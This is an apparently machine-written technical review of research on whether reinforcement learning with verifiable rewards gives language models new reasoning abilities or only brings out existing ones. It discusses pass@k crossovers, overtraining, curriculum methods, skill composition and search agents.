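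The gap also developed gradually within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, the trained 7-billion-parameter model reliably solved many problems that its base model solved only sometimes, but it failed every attempt on more problems than the base model did. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

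Some of the base models' late successes could be guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, the base model gave sound solutions to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Those AIME samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where an answer has to pass every unit test and guessing is close to useless.

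A further test asked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. Its measure was perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

which is low when the base model finds each of the T tokens in a solution easy to predict. Yue and colleagues drew 16 solutions from each model for two AIME problems. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own. This is much weaker evidence than the sampling. There were only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the one step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution contains a decisive token with a probability of one in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

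Learning from a stronger model, unlike RLVR, kept pass@k well above the base model's throughout the curve. This was the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Those solutions brought in outside information, as GPT-3's translations did for the small GPT-3, whereas RLVR only scored the model's own answers. The choice of RLVR method made little difference. After training with each of six methods, the model's pass@1 was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

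### Gains that need little or no teaching

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after RLVR. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

The base model could already solve most of the problems when given several attempts. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved 60% of the problems within four attempts and 91% within 16. Its most likely answer was wrong, but the correct one was a common alternative, so training did not need to find a rare answer.

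Du and colleagues also examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a few recognisable features. RLVR had mainly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When they added the strengthened features to the starting model's hidden state, its accuracy under strict marking rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the marking ignored format. Longer training did improve the answers themselves, as accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps.

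In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether RLVR changes how a model represents mistakes. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the hidden states. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints from an RLVR run. The same method could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer token, but barely at the reasoning steps. The experiment covers one small model and school arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether RLVR changes how models represent harder reasoning.

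If a model already has an ability, a poor training signal may be enough to bring it out. According to Du and colleagues' summary, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards with no useful information about correctness can still raise accuracy by eliciting tendencies left over from pretraining. A purely random reward cannot favour right answers. Its average effect on the weights is zero, for the same reason that training on unselected samples has no effect on average. A consistent gain must come from some other part of the procedure, acting on what the model already does.

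However, the gain may come from memorisation shortcuts that RLVR activates rather than from reasoning, as Yan and colleagues argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). If the pretraining text included the test problems, or close copies of them, even a poor reward signal could lead the model to produce memorised answers. This would still be elicitation, but it would not be evidence of a hidden ability in mathematics.

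According to Bangera and Gupta, Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) recovered the performance of RLVR from a base model without further training. It did this by resampling the model's answers, guided by the likelihood that the model assigns to them. This is close to the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues studied, except that it happens while the model is answering. Because the method changes no weights, none of the gain can come from skills learned in further training. It needs extra computation for every question, whereas RLVR does its extra computation once, during training.

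### Which crossovers are real

Two pass@k curves can cross on a graph by chance. Let D(k) be the trained model's pass@k minus the pass@k of the model before training. A crossover means that D(k) is above zero at some small k and below zero at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k do not test both conditions together. The estimates for 100 and 101 attempts use the same sampled answers, so one unlucky batch can lower the whole right-hand end of a curve.

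Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, computed a band that should contain the entire curve D(k) with 95% confidence. A crossover counted only if the whole band lay above zero at one k and below zero at a later one. Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models. Six of the nine curves appeared to cross, but only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models.

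The curves may cross even when a test fails to confirm it. In simulations based on one of these models, tests with 1,000 problems confirmed a true crossover only 14% of the time. Adding problems helped much more than drawing more answers to each, because a late loss usually depends on a few per cent of the problems.

The token limit can also determine the result, since an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a fine-tuned model further trained with RLVR, on the same problems with three different limits.

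| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparent crossing, not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Confirmed crossing |

Here the short limit hid the crossover by failing the starting model's longer answers. In programming, a limit of 2,000 tokens instead cut off more of the trained models' answers than the starting model's, and the trained models then did worse for every k tested.

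For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and allowed the models 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models had confirmed crossovers. DeepScaleR led its starting model by 7.6 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.0 points with 128. The other, ProRL, went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, one stayed ahead of its starting model up to 128 attempts, and the other ended almost level. Crossovers therefore happen, but they are smaller and less general than the first graphs suggested.

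Bangera and Gupta report that pass@256 can even rise during RLVR, from 94.5% to 96.9% for OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K. But they tested only 128 problems, drawing 256 answers to each, so the rise amounts to three problems. Their comparison also starts at training step 200 rather than with the model before RLVR.

The public models differ in many ways besides their training method, so Yang also trained models from a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four runs used versions of GRPO, and one used supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the harder ones, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. However, only one of the four crossovers passed the strict test, and the uncertainty bands for the differences at 4,096 attempts all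 included zero.

The model trained on reference solutions gained 12 points at the first attempt, about half the 23 points gained by one of the GRPO models. But at 4,096 attempts it still solved 24 more problems than the base model, and the uncertainty band around that difference stayed above zero. This agrees with the earlier contrast between RLVR and learning from a stronger model. Training on outside solutions seems to expand the range of problems a model can solve, while training on scores for its own attempts often does not, at least in short runs.

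### Why training loses solutions

Ideal selection would not produce a crossover. In Li and Liu's starting formula, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. Every success rate between zero and one goes up, so pass@k rises for every k. If the base model overtakes the trained model, something in practical training must have lowered the success rate on some problems.

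In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) finds that the losses from training occur on problems that the base model solves rarely but would usually solve within 256 attempts. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so training seldom has one to reward. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the weights that all problems share, so the model can lose the rare solution before training has ever rewarded it.

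Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems three times. On average, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou then changed the training for problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, replacing the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. With this change, pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. These scores are better evidence than the paper's counts of lost problems, which are hard to reconcile. The paper counts 654 lost problems among those rarely solved, but 201 among all problems.

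#### Practice on problems that are already solved

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, look at the problems that do receive training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. Further practice may make the model more reliable, but it can't improve pass@256 on that problem. In general, the benefit of a small increase in the success rate p is

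d/dp [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

If p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the derivative of pass@256 with respect to p is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Yet training on problems the model already solves this often keeps concentrating its probability on the solutions it samples most. Yuan and colleagues call these updates overtraining when performance is measured by pass@256.

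They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last 15 passes therefore made the model's answers less varied and barely improved its accuracy on new problems.

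An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports this explanation. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they used only problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and to fall further the more successes the problems had. Training on the problems with no successes could only make the model's wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for all other answers.

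Training more heavily on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts can improve pass@256 without creating a new solution. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. Those failed problems therefore include many that the base model could already solve. The paper's final method gave most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. Over four benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points, and its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's. Learning from a checker therefore doesn't have to make a model fall behind its base model within 256 attempts.

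#### Wrong answers that take over

The losses are uneven across hard problems. Yang describes two AIME problems that ProRL's starting model each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. When Yang split the answers into two halves, the difference was just as large in each half, so luck does not explain it.

ProRL and DeepScaleR each lost 33 of the 1,060 competition problems, meaning that the starting model solved them at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. Some of these losses must be due to chance, because a model with an unchanged success rate of one in 128 would fail all of its next 128 attempts 37% of the time. But in an earlier test of ProRL with 22 lost problems, the trained model still had not solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each.

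On the lost problems, nearly all answers ended normally and in the right format. More than half gave the same wrong answer, and in about half the cases this was also the starting model's most common error. Yang then gave ProRL the first part of a correct solution to nine of the problems. With 128 tokens, the model never succeeded. Even with 4,096 tokens, only 17% of its attempts were right, and on five of the nine problems all 32 attempts failed. In one case, the model worked out the step it needed, questioned it and went back to the usual wrong answer. This resembles the effect of sharpening when the model's most common answer is wrong. The checker prevents this on the training problems if the model sometimes finds the right answer, but it does not protect performance on other problems, which depends on the same weights.

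### New successes behind a falling average

When each model has made n attempts at each of m problems, the difference in pass@n is simply

D(n) = (problems gained − problems lost) / m.

A fall in the average score therefore means only that losses outnumber gains. In Yang's test, DeepScaleR's deficit of 2.0 points at 128 attempts came from 33 losses and 12 gains. The average doesn't show those 12 gains, and if even one of them needed a solution that the starting model could never produce, RLVR would have done more than select among solutions the model could already produce.

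Yuan and colleagues counted such gains on 976 problems from three benchmarks. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two passes of ordinary RLVR, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 within 256 attempts. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. They conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve, but that overtraining hides this effect.

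Their own check for noise makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose a problem's success rate has not changed and the two batches of 256 contain c right answers in total. The chance that all c fall in the second batch is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for one right answer, about 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 had a single right answer and only three had five or more. The losses are better supported, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

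A gain that is clearly not noise still may not be a new ability. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each problem in a set, it will fail all 256 attempts on more than a quarter of them. If training raises that rate to 5%, those problems move from unsolved to solved, even though the model could already solve them occasionally before training. The experiment gives good reason not to treat a falling average as proof that nothing was gained, but it does not give a clear example of something the base model could not have done.

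### Whether every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that the trade between first attempts and many attempts is a mathematical necessity. The model in the proof is almost the same as the mixture of sub-models. It has a list of strategies, and strategy j has weight wⱼ and solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ. The overall success rate on that problem is

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ.

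Training multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(τfⱼ), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here fⱼ is strategy j's average success over all problems, and τ is the amount of training so far. Strategies that work on many problems gain weight, and the rest lose it.

Suppose strategy A always solves the same 90 out of 100 problems, and strategy B always solves only the other ten. Their weights start at 80% and 20%. With τ = 4, A's weight rises to 99%.

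| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 89% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The strategies' weights add up to 1, so one can grow only if another shrinks. Proving that the curves must cross requires a second assumption, that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success overall. If a more successful strategy can also solve those problems, the success rate on some problem still falls, but the curves need not cross.

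The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best at one of three problems, in which moving weight to the third strategy doesn't worsen performance on any problem. This is because the third strategy is nearly as good as the other two on their own problems and much better than them on the third. A real network may contain many such generalist strategies, and nobody has measured how specialised its strategies are.

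More importantly, the proof keeps the list of strategies and their abilities fixed. Training can change wⱼ but not qₓⱼ, so it can elicit existing abilities but not teach new ones. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement can't widen what a model can solve is therefore built into the setup. The theorem is still valuable because it works out what a model would lose through selection alone if sub-models compete for a fixed amount of probability, which turns a loose idea into predictions.

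The evidence for those predictions is still thin. Liu trained no models and relied on published scores, including Zhou's. In Zhou's results, ordinary RLVR led the base model by 14.9 points at one attempt and by 3.0 at 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at 256, as the theorem allows. But the version with Zhou's penalty beat the base model at every number of attempts measured. Liu's explanation is that ordinary RLVR loses more at many attempts than it needs to in exchange for its gains at few, and that the improved version will also fall behind the base model at some larger number of attempts. This may be true, but it is hard to test because the predicted loss could always lie beyond the largest number of attempts measured.

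### What follows from a crossover

A confirmed crossover shows that training made some problems harder for the model, because pass@k cannot fall if every success rate stays the same or rises. It doesn't show why, or what happened to the other problems. Training could teach a model ten new skills and damage twenty old ones, and the curves would still cross. The curves may also not cross even if training taught the model no new skills. When Yang tested the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78% of its answers hit the token limit. Two RLVR versions of it stayed ahead at every k up to 128, partly because they had learned to finish their answers.

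Base models solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions solve, within a number of attempts that researchers can practically run. This is stronger evidence for Gwern's account than the crossover, which has therefore received more attention than it deserves. By Li and Liu's definition, most of what RLVR added in these experiments was elicitation.

That verdict still depends on the number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, a language model would solve every problem, as would a program that typed at random. Yang found that results from 256 answers per problem are a poor guide to results from 4,096. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both usually produce no solutions in 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first almost guarantees a solution and the second gives a 4% chance of one. Clear evidence that training taught the model something new would have to come from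 individual problems that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves repeatedly on fresh samples.

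## Training that reaches problems the starting model never solved

A checker can reward only what a model produces, so a problem that the model never solves seems out of reach. GRPO, the method behind most recent experiments, draws a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, that answer's weight in the update is

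Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. When one answer in 16 is right, it gets a weight of about +3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. When all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the rewards teach the model nothing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that this is most likely on the very problems that would extend the model's range.

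"Never solved" usually means that a few hundred attempts failed. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A small rise in that rate also restores the training signal. Raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 100 increases the share of 16-attempt groups that contain a right answer from 0.16% to 15%. Training that extends a model's range therefore needs a source of first successes. These may come from drawing more attempts or from practice on easier problems that use the same skill. Otherwise they have to come from outside the model.

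### Longer training

The ProRL paper (2025) made the best-known case for simply training longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run at NVIDIA, which took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for about 16,000 more GPU-hours. The training set had some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle.

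Such runs tend to stall. NVIDIA used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, initially the starting model. When scores plateaued or fell, it replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and continued training. Under Li and Liu's formula, each replacement lets training multiply a rare answer's odds again, so the answer can become common in stages.

First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. These scores don't show whether the model gained new abilities or got better at selecting solutions it could already produce, and results with many attempts differ by subject. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites the ProRL paper as evidence that long training increases the number of solvable problems on synthetic reasoning tasks. On competition mathematics,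 however, Yang found that the ProRL model solved fewer problems than its starting model when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by how well the model had learned each subject beforehand. They tested this idea on a small network pretrained to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others. The skew they used implies that the most common digit made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest under 3%. They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. Training on common digits reduced the share of images that the network could recognize within several attempts. Training on rare digits raised that share at first, but the network slowly got worse at the common ones and the share fell again. If language models behave the same way, long training will help most where the model has little existing skill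 to lose, as on unfamiliar puzzles. In mathematics, losses on familiar problems could hide gains on hard ones.

Short runs may also miss slow improvements. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning the format. Its reasoning improved more slowly.

But more training steps don't help indefinitely. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had levelled off under the ProRL recipe. With the usual 16 answers per problem, the model stagnated and then got worse over nearly 134 hours. Another run, with 512 answers per problem, passed the first run's final scores on every measure after 98 hours, so the original plateau was partly due to sampling too few answers. Larger groups probably helped because they are more likely to include a correct answer to a hard problem. If a model solves a problem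 once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time, while a group of 512 does 40% of the time.

### Combining known skills

The most direct evidence for new ability comes from experiments that control which skills a model has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the overtraining study) invented a task that cannot have appeared in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "house" into "hs" and then "sh".

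Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The researchers gave it the definitions while it wrote solutions, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model received only the function names, and a checker marked its final answers. This stage used some of the functions, and the researchers tested the model on combinations of the others.

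Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on unseen pairs, from about 5% to 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains that long. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same kind of pairs reached only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three.

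On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of a crossover. The lead shrank on single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve within many attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found only selection among existing abilities because they trained and tested on problems the model could already solve, which left little to gain from learning anything new.

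Training on pairs also changed the mistakes the model made on chains of three. Before, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread the structure in most of the rest. Afterwards, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were errors in a single function. But it had not learned a perfectly general rule. Its 64% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on chains of three if errors were independent, but it reached only about 30%.

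The new skill carried over to Countdown, the number game. The researchers took a model that had also learned two-number Countdown problems and trained it on combinations of string functions, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. Its accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%. Training on single string functions raised accuracy only to 20%, and a model that had learned to combine functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

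This is strong evidence that training can give a model a reusable procedure, but reinforcement learning may instead have restored a habit of attending to nesting that the first stage had suppressed. Llama had presumably seen a great deal of nested code in pretraining. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples, each requiring a single function. That could have taught it to ignore nesting, which was its most common mistake. The transfer to Countdown fits either explanation.

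#### Why other experiments found no combination

Several studies with a similar aim got different results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to algebra chains of three to five parts when the initial fine-tuning included some two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports the same pattern. A model pretrained only on single operations scored 0% on combinations before and after GRPO, but GRPO improved performance when pretraining included a limited amount of combined data.

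Results are much better when training includes combinations that the model can sometimes solve. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, models also did better on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing the skills separately may not be enough to solve combined tasks.

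The shape of the combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones such as a + (b × (c − d)), and kept having trouble with expressions nested on the right. They did, however, solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems with new tree shapes.

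### Knowing the steps and finding the path

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements, taken before training, that could explain these conflicting results. The first is full-solution support, which is how often the starting model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. In practice, this is pass@k for the largest affordable k. The second is primitive coverage. A researcher splits a solution into steps s₁ to sₘ, gives the model everything it needs for one step, and measures the probability qⱼ that it carries out that step. The coverage of problem x is the lowest of these,

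c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ(x),

because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution.

If both numbers are high, training only has to make existing solutions more common. If the model can do the steps but almost never finds a complete solution, the difficulty is in combining them. If both are low, the model probably lacks a step and needs to learn it from other material first. Qu also suggests giving the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If it finishes much more often than when it starts from scratch, that would suggest the difficulty is in finding the path.

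Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 27154 gives 71542 and then 01542. Each problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu prepared three small models in six ways, then gave every version the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding only fully correct working. The table shows accuracy on unseen problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

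| Fine-tuning beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
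| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly, yet none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two learned nothing from reinforcement learning, so being able to perform F and G separately was not enough. Given 100 worked examples of combining them, these two models began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy considerably.

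Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before training, then scored 47.6% afterward. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning, according to the training logs. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough for training to start working. Someone who saw only the test scores would conclude that reinforcement learning had created the ability from nothing.

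The experiment gives much less support to primitive coverage. In the third row, the models scored at most 1% when asked to perform G alone but used it correctly inside some complete solutions, so the isolated test missed a skill they had learned only in context. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the separate steps improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. The models were also small, and the task was artificial, with a known and very short list of steps.

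The abstract of *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a network that knew only the basic steps, having been pretrained on chains of simple symbol replacements. It learned from final-answer rewards alone to solve problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more samples. "Rarely" leaves open the possibility that the network had the occasional successes that Gemma needed.

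### A few worked solutions near the limit

If a model has no successes of its own, a teacher can supply some. Cai and colleagues do this in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, in three separate runs. Problems that it first solves after 33 to 256 attempts are "Frontier", and those it fails throughout are "Beyond".
2. A teacher model writes structured solutions to a few problems from each of these groups, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
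3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some successes.

They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two years of AIME problems and on MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before.

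The teacher wrote between 20 and 43 solutions per round, so each model saw 60 to 103 in total. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands used in some distillation projects, but a solution carries much more information than a checker's mark. At 3 bits per token and 500 tokens per solution, 60 to 103 solutions contain 90,000 to 155,000 bits, while a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. Most of this information concerns wording, but some describes methods that the model may not have known. The paper doesn't name the teacher or test a model trained on the solutions alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from reinforcement learning.

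Some of the gain may not be new reasoning. One starting model, built by DeepSeek to reason at length, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Scores that low suggest that the test cut off its answers or rejected their format, and training may have fixed this. Some problems may also be solved by guessing, because 256 random guesses would include a given AIME answer 23% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests at 256 attempts. The paper also gives conflicting first-attempt scores for some models, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for the same model on MATH-500.

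The method is still a sensible way to handle zero rewards. It also teaches the model something new, at least where the worked solutions contain steps the model would not have found.

### Agents that look things up

A model that can use tools has another way to reach new answers, because each action can bring in information for the next. To find out which country a film's director comes from, for example, the model has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. If it can search only once, more attempts won't help unless it already knows one of the facts.

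In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore count both attempts and rounds of interaction. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use the tool for up to T rounds. It equals ordinary pass@k when T = 0, and the same formula estimates PASS@(k,T) for every T. The paper defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with T rounds and unlimited attempts, but measures it with 64 attempts.

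The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool, then trained one version with GRPO on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on expert searches for the same questions. They tested three kinds of problem: mathematics without search, comparison questions that need two independent searches, and "bridge" questions like the one about the director. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was allowed.

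| Problems | Starting model | Fine-tuned on expert searches | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the starting model did slightly better with one attempt, scoring 36.3% to the GRPO model's 33.5%. The GRPO model moved ahead at around four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Zhai and colleagues interpret this widening gap as a true expansion of what the agent can do.

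The numbers are too small to support such a firm conclusion. The GRPO model gained five bridge questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The model also gained three mathematics problems and lost three, although training on searches should hardly have affected those. The difference between GRPO and fine-tuning is more convincing. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the GRPO model solved nine, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

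Fine-tuning may have done worse because it made the searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model tried an average of 40 different search sequences, the GRPO model 46, and the fine-tuned model 15. Outside demonstrations reduced the range of problems the model could solve here, although they had increased it in the mathematics experiments.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also close to Gwern's. They conclude that GRPO reweighted the model's existing strategies towards those that more often led to a correct answer, without adding many new ones. Neither the starting model nor the GRPO model gained much from more than two searches, so training had not taught the agent to use longer sequences of searches. The new facts came from the search tool. In this report's terms, the result is elicitation, even though the paper describes it as teaching new capabilities.

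### A rise that came early and stopped

Most of these experiments used small models, and large ones might behave differently. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for each token. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

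They call the two phases discovery and sharpening, and they see the first as expanding the model's reasoning boundary. Yet they describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" since pretraining and write that training "unlocks latent capabilities". They also state that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from the pretraining data. On this reading, both phases elicit abilities the model already had. The first brings out solutions that the starting model would usually miss even in 1,024 attempts, and the second makes them reliable.

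The curve fits that reading but does not prove it. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%, while pass@1 barely changes. A new procedure could produce the same curve, and so could a change in answer length or format, because the training rewarded properly structured answers and raised the token limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to examine the newly solved problems and estimate how often the base model could solve each one with the same token limit.

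### Whether a new combination is a new ability

If only new basic steps count as new abilities, almost none of these results qualify. Few human achievements would either, since a new proof consists mostly of known steps in a new order. Qu argues that whether training adds an ability can be judged only relative to what a particular starting model could do. Qu counts training as more than sharpening if it makes complete solutions easy to find when they were previously absent or extremely rare, even if the model already knew every step.

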